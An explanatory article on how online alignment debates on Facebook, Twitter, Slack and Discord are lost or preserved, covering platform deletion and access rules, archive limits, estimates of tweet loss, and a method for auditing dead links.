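# Alignment arguments on Facebook, Twitter, Slack and Discord, and how they are preserved

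## Why alignment arguments are made on Facebook, Twitter, Slack and Discord

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend, including systems that may eventually surpass human abilities. Many early alignment arguments came from writers who knew one another online and had no journal of their own. Some of those arguments appeared only on Facebook, Twitter, Slack or Discord.

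Facebook and Twitter (X since 2023) are social platforms, where people post to followers or groups. A Facebook post can be as long as an essay, and readers can comment below it. Twitter posts are usually short, so people write longer arguments as threads, which are chains of posts in which the author replies to their own previous post. Slack and Discord are chat platforms, where users join a "workspace" (Slack) or a "server" (Discord) and exchange messages in channels, usually one per topic.

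For someone looking for an old argument, who can read it matters more than which platform it is on. Anyone the platform lets in can read a public post, though its author can later delete it or narrow its audience. Only members of a private Facebook group can read its posts. A channel message is visible to people who have joined the workspace or server, and an outsider with a link to it will usually see a sign-in page.

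An argument can be unreachable for three reasons. Someone may have deleted it, and then the reader needs a copy that somebody saved in time. It may be open only to people with an account or membership, and then the reader needs a member who is willing to look. Or it may be online and open but impossible to find without the link, and then the reader needs another source that links to it.

### A first draft on Facebook

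A researcher might choose Facebook to get a first draft out quickly, as one early case shows. On 27 October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, to ask about its plans. He brought two sceptics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky asked who was doing what. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and then its only full-time researcher, answered that he had to describe a batch of open problems in Friendly AI as fast as he could, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Friendly AI was his name for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial by design.

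Yudkowsky did so for at least one problem. MIRI's *2013 in Review* says that an earlier paper had taken about two months of researcher time, and the institute wanted a process that used as little of that time as possible. Yudkowsky therefore posted his thoughts on a new problem to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into posts for LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had founded. The first, Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), appeared in December. According to a note in its comments, Yudkowsky answered questions on Facebook for several hours, and he and others then commented heavily on Bensinger's drafts. MIRI gives no date for the Facebook posts, but they were probably written in the weeks after the October remark, which refers to the task as still to come.

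Facebook allowed fast discussion with many people asking questions, but it did not make the arguments clear. Clarity was MIRI's weak point. Researchers it hoped to recruit complained most often that its work was too informal or too hard to follow, which is why a second writer, Bensinger, was involved. One reader who had enjoyed the Facebook discussion thanked him for explaining a part that had confused people there, so the questions may well have shown him where an explanation was missing.

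The original Facebook posts were less well preserved. A commenter on the finished post regrets that they "were deleted", along with the only endorsement Yudkowsky had given one of that commenter's comments. Another commenter pastes in part of the discussion, explaining that only people with Facebook accounts could view it. Both may be right, since the posts may have been deleted after the discussion was copied, or only some of them may have been deleted.

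The finished post contains nothing like the rescued stretch. The open problem was naturalized induction, which is how a reasoner can learn about the world while treating its own thinking as a process inside that world. AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, leaves the agent outside its environment. Yudkowsky called such models Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. He held that an agent needs uncertain, revisable "bridge" hypotheses that connect its perceptions to the physical things it believes in, including its own hardware.

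On Facebook, Kaj Sotala asked why nobody had mentioned Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who had published a version of AIXI with the agent embedded in the world. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked for a statement of the problem in Orseau and Ring's notation and an explanation of why their 2012 paper had not already solved it. Yudkowsky replied that the paper models the environment as a Turing machine with a special tape for the agent. He said that an agent with its own tape is still separate from its environment, and that the paper has no bridging laws.

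Two people disagreed. One, posting as Tsvi BT, argued that the tape is only an aid to the imagination. Once the agent is in place at the first time step, the environment can overwrite or destroy it like anything else, so no boundary remains. Tsvi BT considered the resulting standard for a good agent correct in outline but nearly useless, since meeting it amounts to building a good AI. Tsvi BT also found a flaw that Yudkowsky had not mentioned. The formula bases value on the agent's state alone, when it should use the state of the whole environment. The other, Joshua Fox, quoted the paper's statement that the environment uses the agent's tape like any other working memory.

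In his second reply, Yudkowsky relied less on the tape. He wrote that letting the environment change the agent in arbitrary ways does not explain how an agent could represent itself within a universe. He granted that Orseau and Ring had set themselves a valid challenge, but he would not have counted their equation as progress if he had written it himself. He thought the paper lacked a well-posed smaller problem. The disagreement had moved from whether the paper removes the boundary to what counts as progress on removing it, and his opponents' point about the tape remained largely unanswered. Muehlhauser sent Yudkowsky's first criticism to Orseau, who had no time for a Facebook discussion but let Muehlhauser post part of a private answer.

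Bensinger's essay explains the problem more clearly than the thread does. But it doesn't mention Orseau and Ring, so someone who read only the essay would not know that anyone had raised this objection or how Yudkowsky responded to it.

### The move away from LessWrong

MIRI used Facebook to draft posts for LessWrong, but within a few years many writers had stopped moving their posts to LessWrong. Yudkowsky had founded the site in March 2009 and filled it with essays he had written for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The EA Forum's entry on LessWrong dates the shift away from the site to around 2013, when Yudkowsky gave most of his attention to fan fiction and Scott Alexander, another regular writer, started his own blog. For years afterward, Yudkowsky wrote what amounted to a blog on Facebook.

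Readers have disagreed about why the site faded. A commenter on the LessWrong post *facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine* says that one person with a vision had built the site, and that it slowly declined after he considered his work there finished. Others complained that it was neglected, with no clear owner and only part-time help on the software. Neither explanation depends on Facebook being a better place to argue, because the best-known author had left and readers followed him.

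In 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued for returning to LessWrong in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She believed the world's chances of survival depended on people thinking together in a way that accumulates, about technical problems in AI safety and about everything around them. Salamon used "conversation" to mean that people reply to one another, share terms, build on arguments the group has come to accept, and point out errors in the expectation that the author will answer or change course. This works best when everyone can assume that everyone else has read the same body of writing. LessWrong had once provided that shared reading. Good work was still appearing in 2016, but in a group of five people, nobody could assume the other four had seen a given post.

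Salamon also saw why the problem would not fix itself. Posting in a shared place takes extra work, and most of the benefit goes to the group rather than to the person posting. An author choosing between a quick Facebook post and a careful essay on a half-empty forum will sensibly pick Facebook, which leaves the group worse off. Salamon promised to post on LessWrong more often and named others who planned to do the same, including Sarah Constantin, whose essay *A Return to Discussion* was part of the same campaign. In 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz followed with *Against Facebook*, which attacked the platform itself, partly for its poor comment threading. When replies do not appear under the comments they answer, later readers have to guess who was answering whom.

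### What authors gained

The replies to these critics give the fullest account of why people posted on Facebook, and much of it is that they felt less nervous there. The comment box is small, the type is plain and the page is cluttered, so nobody mistakes a post for a finished essay. Some writers said they posted thoughts there that they would never have written up for a blog, and that on LessWrong they expected readers to pick at every sentence. According to one defence from April 2017, people comment freely on Facebook because they don't expect others to repeat their words forever. If that is right, preserving these threads removes part of what made people willing to write in them.

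Writers also used Facebook because their friends and colleagues were already scrolling there, and most of them would not click through to a blog. When a writer published elsewhere and shared the link on Facebook, the serious discussion often still took place under the Facebook post. Yudkowsky also valued how easy it was to block a troublesome commenter on Facebook.

A persistent critic on LessWrong answered that these were reasons to post on Facebook, but not to host the writing there. Yudkowsky could keep a blog and paste the full text of each entry into Facebook. His readers would not have to click through, and he would control a copy that search engines could reach. If he wanted to block people, he could require a Facebook login for comments on the blog, or leave the comments on Facebook. A designer could reproduce the casual look, though the critic doubted that looks had much influence.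 The critic concluded that Yudkowsky had never weighed the alternatives.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because Yudkowsky already had other blogs to write on and had given his reasons for preferring Facebook. The practical proposal to paste the full text is stronger. It takes an author a minute or two and preserves the original if Facebook or the author later removes the post. It does less to preserve the discussion underneath. In the naturalized induction case, the finished argument was safe on LessWrong, but the objections nearly vanished. Keeping those as well requires something like the software that Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, wrote to show Facebook comments on his own site. Even then, comments written on the blog do not appear on Facebook, so the discussion stays split.

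Later changes to LessWrong served as an informal test of the theory that authors had left because they lacked better tools. The rebuilt site let established authors delete comments on their own posts and ban commenters from them, and critics said at the time that the site's team had made the rules to suit Yudkowsky. By one user's account, the changes did not bring him back. He was by then spending more time on Twitter than on Facebook, though Twitter offered even less discussion, and the same user rarely saw a sustained exchange under his posts there. This is one observer's impression of one author, but it suggests that audience size mattered more than the tools or the quality of the replies.

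### Twitter and the chat servers

Arguments on Twitter differ from those on Facebook partly because authors reach more strangers and lose the sense of talking among friends. The 2017 defence of Facebook described Twitter as more of a stage, where many people find it hard to speak because too many others are watching. It also rated Twitter's threading as worse than Facebook's.

People disagree about whether those who work on alignment should be on Twitter. When a newcomer asked for a list of accounts to follow, one person replied that Twitter is unusually good for trying out early ideas on researchers and meeting them, but that a newsletter is better for keeping up with new papers and less addictive. A critic on LessWrong advised against using Twitter at all, arguing that the quick cycle of posting and approval trains regular users to think briefly, without context, and in terms of status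 and conflict. The critic thought alignment researchers had the most to lose because their work depends on careful thought. Another reader, who occasionally looked up people worth listening to, reported that these people were repeatedly in quarrels with opponents who had chosen their positions for political reasons.

None of the participants offered measurements, and one expected to come to no harm. They partly agreed on a compromise, in which researchers think and write elsewhere and use Twitter only to share the result. The stern opponent granted that this is less bad because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. It also helps preservation, since an essay can survive after the tweet linking to it disappears. However, the newcomer's adviser was recommending Twitter for half-formed ideas, which are seldom written up as essays.

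Chat servers offer the small audience and low bar for speaking that Facebook's defenders valued, with faster replies. EleutherAI's Discord is the clearest example of a server that is also a research group. Volunteers formed the collective there in 2020 to build large language models that anyone could download. Its members have discussed alignment in channels alongside those for engineering, and newcomers can join and read. In 2021, MIRI used Discord for a series of long written debates between invited researchers, which it then published. Slack workspaces are harder to list because laboratories, training programmes and research projects use them for daily work and admit people by invitation. Outsiders tend to learn of an argument on Slack only when a participant mentions it publicly.

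Senior researchers still argue in places that are awkward to search. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had an exchange in February 2026 whose original is already hard to reach.

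## How posts and messages become unreachable on each platform

How long an exchange stays readable depends mostly on the platform's rules. Facebook and Twitter keep posts until someone removes them, but show little to readers without an account. Slack deletes old messages from free workspaces. Discord keeps messages indefinitely, but search engines cannot index its channels.

### Facebook

A Facebook post can be visible to everyone, the writer's friends, a hand-picked list or the writer alone. The writer can change this years later, and a single setting limits all old public posts to friends. A link can therefore stop working for most readers even though the post still exists and the writer's friends may still be able to open it.

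A Facebook group's privacy setting determines who can see its posts. Facebook's *Privacy Matters* (2020) describes posts in public groups as visible to anyone on or off Facebook, and posts in private groups as visible only to members. Davis (2019), in *Making Groups Privacy Settings Easier to Understand*, announced that these two settings would replace the earlier three (public, closed and secret), so a group described as "closed" in a 2014 source is now private. EFF, the American digital-rights organisation, explains in its advice to group administrators that they separately choose whether a group appears in Facebook's search. A group missing from search results may therefore still exist.

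A reader without a Facebook account usually gets less than "Off Facebook" suggests. They can often see the text of a public post, but a sign-in prompt tends to cover the comments. Readers of the naturalized induction discussion had the same problem in 2013. The prompt therefore hides most of the objections to an argument, which are the part least likely to exist anywhere else.

Old Facebook posts are hard to find even for a reader who is signed in. Facebook's search ranks results instead of listing every match, and searching for an exact phrase from a ten-year-old post often fails to find it. A reader who knows roughly when the author wrote the post will usually do better by filtering the posts on the author's profile by year.

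Programs cannot do this searching for a reader. Outside software requests data from a platform through its application programming interface (API), and Meta, Facebook's owner, has closed most of the useful parts of its API. It withdrew the API for group content in April 2024, and that August it shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers.

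Facebook sets no age at which a post expires, so deletion is the main danger. When an author deletes a post, all the comments under it disappear too, including those by other people. Deleting an account removes its owner's comments from other people's posts. Deactivating an account hides its posts, but they reappear if the owner reactivates it.

The owner of a Facebook account has 30 days to cancel its deletion. After that, the account is gone for good, according to eSafety's *How to deactivate or delete Facebook*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. Meta's help pages still gave the 30-day period in April 2026, according to *Can You Delete Messenger Messages on Both Sides?*, a guide from the software vendor Messenger Bot. That guide says removing everything the person posted can take up to 90 days, while Techlicious, a consumer technology site, quotes Facebook as applying the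 90 days to backup copies and logs. The 30-day limit matters more to someone trying to recover an argument, because other users cannot read the posts while Facebook clears them.

According to Facebook's *Deactivating or Deleting Your Account* (2022), friends may still have the private messages that a person sent them before deleting the account. If two people moved their argument from the comments into Messenger, the Messenger part may survive in the other person's inbox. Facebook also deletes any Page that only the departing person controls, according to the same help page, and this could include a small organisation's page.

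Before deleting an account, its owner can download a personal data export, a file that the platform provides on request. The export contains the owner's posts and comments but not other people's replies, so rebuilding a debate from exports requires one from each participant.

### Twitter

Until June 2023, people without a Twitter account could read a tweet or profile by following a link to it, according to Android Authority. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites it considers at risk, keeps a chronology of the change. Twitter began requiring people to sign in to search in mid-April 2023. On 30 June it closed all tweets to people without accounts, and Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, blamed extreme levels of data scraping. Twitter quietly reopened single tweets on 5 July, but only signed-in users could still see feeds and threads.

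Readers who aren't signed in to X (formerly Twitter) can view a single public post if they have its address. If they open a link to a thread, they see only the first post, according to Archive Team. That post often just announces the argument that follows. X's *About public and protected Posts* still describes public posts as visible to anyone, with or without an account.

Signed-in readers can search X, but a post missing from the results may still exist. X says its search may not show every post, for reasons that can include an unconfirmed email address or potentially sensitive content. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, when X restricts a post for breaking its rules, it can also remove the post from search or make it discoverable only on the author's profile. It is worth scrolling through that profile before concluding that a post is gone. Google and other search engines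 may also index public posts, though X does not control what they show.

An author can also hide an account's whole history at once, from everyone except approved followers, by protecting the account. This includes posts that used to be public, and permanent links to them stop working for everyone else. Existing followers keep their access unless the author blocks them, so a researcher looking for an old post can ask a long-standing follower.

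Deleting one tweet can split a thread, because each tweet replies to the one before. If the author deletes the fifth of ten, the other nine stay on X, but nothing links the fourth to the sixth. A reader who starts at the top may not get past the fourth tweet, and one who opens the tenth can scroll up only as far as a notice that a post is unavailable. Every reply also carries the ID of the tweet that opened the conversation, so a program with API access can still gather the later tweets, but a person using a browser would have to find them one by one. X has no way to delete posts in bulk, so an author who deletes old tweets by hand is likely to leave gaps like this.

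When a post on X (formerly Twitter) is unavailable, the notice in its place does not give the reason. According to X, the author may have deleted the post, deactivated or protected the account, or blocked the reader. Someone who suspects a block can look from a different account, and a follower can check whether the account is protected. X separately labels posts from suspended accounts and posts it withholds in one country, which readers elsewhere can still open.

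According to X's *How to delete a Post*, deleting a tweet also removes plain reposts of it, but posts that quote it with a comment remain, as do posts into which someone pasted the text. Copies on other websites also remain. People often quote their opponents in heated arguments, so the most disputed tweets are probably the most likely to leave traces after deletion.

Closing an X account removes everything after a 30-day period of deactivation. According to X's *How to deactivate your account*, the owner must request a copy of their data before deactivating, and afterwards X makes the username available to other people. Someone who follows an old handle may arrive at a stranger's profile. X's policy, as Archive Team records it, also lets the company permanently remove accounts after prolonged inactivity, which it counts from 30 days without a login. Musk announced in May 2023 that the company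 was purging accounts with no activity for several years, then said that it would archive them, but readers have no way to use such an archive.

#### The end of free API access

Volunteers once did much of their copying through Twitter's free API. On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access. Shehata reports in *Twitter shut off API access* that many community tools stopped working as a result, and that the software researcher Andy Matuschak gave up on a planned tool because there was no open API.

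The replacement was expensive for hobbyists. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes a flat-rate system with two paid plans, at $200 and $5,000, both with restrictive usage limits. A limited free plan also survived until February 2026. X then moved its active users to pay-per-use pricing with a one-time $10 voucher, and kept free access only for apps that serve the public good (*X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026).

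In July 2026, X listed a price of half a cent to read a post through its API, or a tenth of a cent for people retrieving their own posts through their own app. At the standard rate, a ten-tweet thread costs five cents. The roughly 60,000 posts by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Shehata wanted to search would cost $300 if the API returned them all. It may not, since Archive Team gives 3,200 tweets as the normal limit for one account. For someone who wants a single thread, setting up a developer account is now a larger obstacle than the fee. Paying does not recover deleted tweets, because X no longer makes their text and metadata public.

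A personal data export avoids the 3,200-tweet limit because it contains every tweet its owner has posted and not deleted. Some users have given their exports to the Community Archive, a public collection.

### Slack

Search engines cannot get past Slack's sign-in page to index its messages. Slack is also the only one of the four platforms that removes messages because of their age. According to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*, members of a free workspace can view and search only the last 90 days of messages. Slack hides older messages and permanently deletes them after a year, or after 90 days if the workspace's owner chooses.

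Until 26 August 2024, Slack kept hidden messages for the lifetime of a free workspace, so a group could recover its early discussions by paying. Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* announced rolling deletion from that date. Paying now restores only the 275 days of messages between the 90-day limit and the one-year limit, and Slack cannot recover anything it has deleted. An alignment discussion held in a free workspace in 2021 has probably gone, unless someone exported it or upgraded the workspace in time. Slack offers eligible non-profit organisations a free or discounted paid plan, and a research charity on such a plan can keep its whole history.

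Slack workspace owners and administrators can export messages, but ordinary members cannot. On every plan, the export covers public channels and includes links to files but not the files. *Import from Slack*, by the rival chat platform Zulip, notes that the export includes public messages too old for members to search. On a free workspace, these are now messages between 90 days and one year old, so an administrator who exports them in time can save about nine months of discussion that nobody in the workspace can see.

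Private channels and direct messages are harder to export. According to Slack, owners on the Free and Pro plans must apply to the company and show a legal order, members' consent or a legal right to the data. Consent is the realistic option for a research group whose members agree. Owners on the two more expensive plans can apply for a tool that exports everything, if the law permits it.

Under the one-year setting, Slack keeps no record of edits or deletions, so even a complete export contains only the final wording of each message. In a channel shared by two organisations, each organisation's retention settings apply to its own members' messages. If one laboratory deletes messages after 90 days and the other keeps everything, a later reader will find only the second laboratory's side of the conversation.

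Slack also limited bulk copying through its API in 2025. *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) applies to commercial apps that Slack has not approved for its app store. New installations of those apps can request channel history once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, copying 100,000 messages takes more than four and a half days, not counting the separate requests for replies in threads. Slack said it wanted to stop unvetted software from extracting large amounts of sensitive conversation.

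An app that a workspace builds for its own use is exempt. It can fetch 1,000 messages per request and make at least 50 requests a minute, so it could retrieve the same 100,000 messages in about two minutes. The 2025 change therefore seriously hinders an outside company's archiving product, but hardly affects a member who can write a short script and has the administrator's permission.

### Discord

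Search engines can't read Discord channels because doing so requires an account and membership in the server, even if the server has thousands of members and lets anyone join. EleutherAI's server is open to newcomers, but someone who searches Google for a phrase from one of its channels probably won't find the conversation. A server's owner can install software that republishes channels as ordinary web pages, but few discussion servers do this.

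Newcomers join a Discord server through an invitation link, which expires after seven days by default, though its creator can choose a shorter period or no expiry. A link in an old blog post may therefore have stopped working even if the server is still active. This is one of the easier failures to repair, because a current member can issue a new invitation.

Once inside, a member can usually scroll back to the first message in a channel, because Discord doesn't limit message history by age on any plan. Authors can delete their own messages, and moderators can delete anyone's. Deleting an account removes less than it does on Facebook or Twitter, since the messages stay in place under a "Deleted User" label. Later readers may not be able to tell who made an argument, or whether two deleted accounts belonged to the same person.

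The owner of a Discord server can permanently delete a channel or the whole server, and Discord has no built-in way to export the history first. Members can request their own data, which includes the messages they sent but not the replies. Third-party programs can copy whole channels, though some ways of using them break Discord's terms of service.

Engadget reported that Discord would start using temporary links, which expire after 24 hours, for files that people share outside the platform. The change was meant to stop criminals from distributing malware through permanent links. gHacks' *Discord makes file links temporary to fight abuse* explains that Discord renews the links automatically for people reading inside the app, but an expired link returns a "not found" error anywhere else. If someone copies a discussion into a document and leaves the diagrams as links, the diagrams will be missing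 the next day.

Discord may still host a file after its link expires. In 2024 Donut Team, which runs a forum for game modifications, warned its members that Discord links in old topics had stopped working. It told them to paste the dead link into a private Discord chat, which can restore access to the file if Discord still hosts it. Software can do the same through Discord's API, as the documentation for *Discord CDN Proxy* describes. Neither method works once someone has deleted the original message or the server.

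### Why web archives miss these pages

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine use a crawler, a program that requests a web address and stores the response. This works well for blogs, whose text is in the first response. Facebook and Twitter instead send mostly code, which the reader's browser must run to fetch the posts, and more posts load as the reader scrolls or clicks. A crawler that doesn't run the code stores a page without the posts. Even if it runs the code, it has no account, so it stores a sign-in page or the first tweet of a thread.

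Until December 2020, Twitter had a lightweight mobile site that was easier to archive because it worked without JavaScript and split long pages of tweets across separate addresses instead of loading more as the reader scrolled. Archive Team now reports that the Wayback Machine cannot save pages from x.com at all, and that a program that used to feed tweets into it no longer works.

Other archives do somewhat better. Archive.today can save x.com pages, and Ghostarchive signs in with its own Twitter account. The Wayback Machine can also save a copy from a site that turns tweets into images, but a text search won't find the words in an image, and anyone using the copy has to trust that site.

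A tweet's date therefore affects the odds that an archive holds a readable copy. Crawlers could read a thread from 2016 for years, so the Wayback Machine may hold a capture, or stored copy, from that time. Crawlers never had that access to a thread from 2024. In either case, someone has to open the capture to check it, because an entry in an archive's calendar may be a stored login screen.

No public institution preserves the posts that become unreachable. The US Library of Congress announced in 2010 that it would acquire every public tweet since March 2006, but by 2016 it had not opened the collection to readers. In 2017 it said that it would keep only tweets about major news, which would exclude an obscure thread about decision theory.

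Crawlers could not copy Slack and Discord conversations even if they ran the code better, because they are not members. Copies almost always originate with a member.

### The same ten messages on four platforms

Suppose an author and a critic argue about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. They alternate messages, with the author going first. On Facebook, message 1 is a public post and the others are separate comments beneath it. On Twitter, each message replies to the one before. On Slack, they use a public channel in a free workspace, and on Discord, they use a channel that all members of a server can read. In the second year the author deletes message 5, and in the fourth year the critic deletes their account. The platforms' 2026 rules apply throughout.

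A stranger has a link to message 1 but no account. The table compares what the stranger can read with what someone who has signed in or joined can read.

| Platform and reader | After one day | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, stranger | Message 1, perhaps some comments | Message 1, perhaps some comments | Message 1, perhaps some comments |
| Facebook, signed in | All ten | All ten | 1, 3, 7 and 9 |
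| Twitter, stranger | Message 1 | Message 1 | Message 1 |
| Twitter, signed in | All ten | All ten | 1, 3, 7 and 9, with the chain broken |
| Slack, stranger | None | None | None |
| Slack, member | All ten | None | None |
| Discord, stranger | None | None | None |
| Discord, member | All ten | All ten | All except 5 |

On Facebook and Twitter, what the stranger can see hardly changes in five years, because the sign-in rules determine it from the first day. The signed-in reader loses message 5, because the author deleted it, and all five of the critic's messages, because the critic's account was closed. Only the author's side of the debate remains, so the author seems to answer objections that nobody can read. On Facebook the four surviving messages still appear on one page, but on Twitter the reader has to look for messages 3, 7 and 9 on the author's profile.

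On Slack's free plan, members can no longer see the discussion after 90 days. An administrator could still export the messages or pay to restore them until they are a year old. After that, Slack may delete them at any time, so later deletions by the author and the critic make no difference. On a paid plan that keeps all history, members would still have nine of the ten messages after five years.

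The Discord server preserves the most, but only members can read it. If the stranger had received an invitation on the first day and used it within a week, they could have read everything. A year later, they would need a new invitation. After five years, a member can read all of the critic's messages, but the critic's name no longer appears on them.

The best person to ask for help depends on the platform. On Facebook and Twitter, each participant controls their own part of the argument, and the most useful contact is a participant who has kept a data export. On Slack, it is whoever administered the workspace while the messages still existed. On Discord, any current member can help, as long as the owner has not deleted the server.

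### Failure modes by platform

| What goes wrong | Facebook | Twitter | Slack | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader has no account | Post often visible, comments mostly hidden | Single posts visible, threads hidden | Nothing visible | Nothing visible |
| Author deletes one message | Deleting a post removes all its comments | Leaves a gap that breaks the thread | Leaves a gap in the channel | Leaves a gap in the channel |
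| Participant closes their account | Their posts and comments go | Their posts go, and others can take the username | Their messages stay | Their messages stay without a name |
| Author or owner restricts access | Narrower audience or private group | Protected account closes old posts too | Private channel | Private channel or lapsed invitation |
| Time passes | No expiry, but old posts are hard to find | No expiry, but X may remove inactive accounts | Free plan hides after 90 days and deletes after a year | No expiry |
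| One decision removes everything | Administrator deletes the group | X suspends the account | Owner deletes the workspace | Owner deletes the server |
| Copy omits attached files | Possible if the copy holds only text | Possible if the copy holds only text | Standard exports hold links only | Links fail outside Discord after 24 hours |
| Search engines miss it | Often, especially comments | Often, especially threads | Always | Almost always |
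| Web archives miss it | Usually | Usually since 2023 | Always | Almost always |
| Nobody can export the whole exchange | Users can export only their own part | Users can export only their own part, but the API sells access to public posts | Administrators can export public channels | No built-in export, and users get only their own part |

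## Estimating how much has been lost

Nobody knows what share of the alignment arguments on these platforms has disappeared, because nobody listed them while they were up. A deleted Facebook post leaves no gap on its author's profile. Outsiders cannot count the surviving or missing messages in a private Slack workspace.

Researchers who study deletion copy posts as they appear and check later which ones remain. It is too late to do this for a debate from 2016, because the copying has to start on the day of the post. Platforms also restrict what researchers may keep. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) quotes a clause in Twitter's developer agreement that requires anyone storing tweets to delete their copy when the original is removed. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not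 delete their existing datasets. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar rule at Meta, which sends researchers lists of posts to remove. Researchers who comply can still report how many posts disappeared but can no longer show their contents.

An estimate of how many alignment posts have been lost has to come from studies of posts on other subjects, from the links in old essays, or from comparing two incomplete lists of alignment posts.

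### What studies of other posts suggest

The best-known figure comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues collected 3,000 public tweets every half hour from 8 March to 27 April 2023, about 4.8 million in all, and checked them daily until 15 June. By then 18% were no longer visible. In 60% of these cases the whole account had closed or gone private, and in the rest the author had deleted the individual tweet.

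A tenth of the tweets disappeared within a week, and half of all those that disappeared did so within six days. Replies lasted better than average, with 12% missing at the end. The missing tweets tended to come from newer accounts with few followers, so an established researcher arguing in replies would probably lose less than 18% in three months. A thread from 2015 has had much longer than that to disappear.

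Pfeffer and colleagues tested random samples of tweets up to five years old. After a month 84.4% were still available. For tweets at least a month old, they fitted this curve:

share still available = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017 × age in days)

The curve estimates that about 68% of tweets are still available after one year and 48% after five. It never falls below 46%, which surprised the researchers. In a separate test on tweets from twenty online outrage storms between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than half were missing by March 2022, which fits the curve fairly well. The researchers warned that the curve could not account for a mass departure from Twitter, and Musk bought the company later that year.

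Losses also may not level off. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of online misinformation, reports that links in fact checks failed quickly just after publication, then slowly, then gradually faster again.

Older studies found smaller losses. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, could still retrieve 81.4% of 147 million tweets about news events from 2012 to 2016 when he checked in May 2016. Fang, Dudek and Costas (2020), in *The stability of Twitter metrics*, checked 2.6 million tweets that mentioned popular scientific papers and found 14.3% unavailable at least 18 months after posting. The 2022 curve would put the loss at nearly 40% by that age. The difference may be because Twitter changed between the two studies, because people who tweet about papers delete less, or both. Tweets about papers are the closest match here to alignment discussion, although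 the count includes plain reposts.

Newer figures for Twitter are scarce because the company now charges so much for data. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) describes a project that had retrieved 10,000 tweets from a published list when new prices made the rest unaffordable. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) gives a more recent figure, but for accounts rather than tweets. Of 6.9 million accounts that posted in English during two weeks in autumn 2024, 93.5% still had a profile that the researchers could retrieve later. The share of tweets still available must be lower, since people also delete tweets from accounts they keep.

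The other recent measurements are from TikTok. *PoliTok-DE*, a dataset that Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues published in 2025 and have since extended, covers 743,588 posts about the German federal election from January to April 2025. When they checked again in June 2026, 39.7% of the posts had gone. Creators had deleted or hidden about two thirds of the missing posts, and TikTok had removed or restricted the rest. The Twitter curve gives a loss of about 36% for posts of the same age, which is surprisingly close for a different platform and a later period. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) reports that 12% of videos had been deleted after 26 days and 20% after 215, not counting videos that creators had made private.

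Controversial posts may disappear faster. Bekavac and Mayer recorded what TikTok recommended to a test account before the same German election. At their last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. TikTok's moderators may explain part of the difference, and they would have little reason to remove a thread about AI goals. But people also delete posts they regret, which could easily happen after a heated alignment argument.

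These figures suggest that 15% to 40% of public alignment tweets become unavailable within about a year and a half, and perhaps half within five years. This is a guess based on other people's posts, and it does not cover Facebook threads, Slack or Discord. The figures also average over millions of users, whereas a small number of people wrote much of the early alignment discussion. The loss could be far above the average if one of them closes an account.

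### Auditing the links in old posts

An audit of links from old alignment posts to Facebook, Twitter and Discord would show how much of the linked material is still available. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of LessWrong or the EA Forum.

The closest thing to an estimate is in croissanthology's *Archiving your own internet*, which compares link rot (links that no longer lead to the page they once did) on two websites. Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's old blog, had about ten times as much as the website of Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has software that archives the pages he links to. An AI model built the comparison, and a commenter warned that it might count some live pages as dead because many sites now block automated visitors.

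An auditor of alignment arguments should choose the set of source posts before looking at any links, for example every LessWrong post on AI from 2013 to 2022. The auditor then extracts the links from the posts and their comments, including shortened addresses and Discord invitations. A twitter.com link and an x.com link with the same post number count as one. The auditor should also save the sentence around each link, because it may be the only surviving description of a missing argument.

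It helps to check the links in an early copy of each source post, because the owner may have since repaired or removed dead ones. *How bad is link rot on my blog* (2024) describes a blogger who checks old entries daily, replaces dead links with archived copies and removes those that cannot be replaced, so an audit of that blog's current pages would underestimate the loss. It also helps to sort results by the year of the source post, as *I looked at 17,702 links I've saved since 2009* does for a personal collection.

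Next, the auditor opens each link in a private browser window without signing in. A person has to check the result, because software usually relies on a status code, the number a server returns to report success or an error. Chapekis and colleagues counted a web page as gone only if its domain had vanished or the server returned one of nine error codes, and they counted doubtful pages as still available. That rule is sensible for ordinary websites, but on Facebook it would count a sign-in page as a success.

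Any link that fails needs a second test from a signed-in account, and another on a later day. About 6% of the tweets in the Pew sample disappeared and then came back, perhaps because an author had made an account private for a while. The results can then go into four groups:

| Result | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Live | The post opens without an account |
| Closed | The post opens only for someone who has signed in, joined or been accepted as a follower |
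| Deleted | Nobody can open the post, including people who used to have access |
| Copied elsewhere | An archive, repost or long quotation contains the text |

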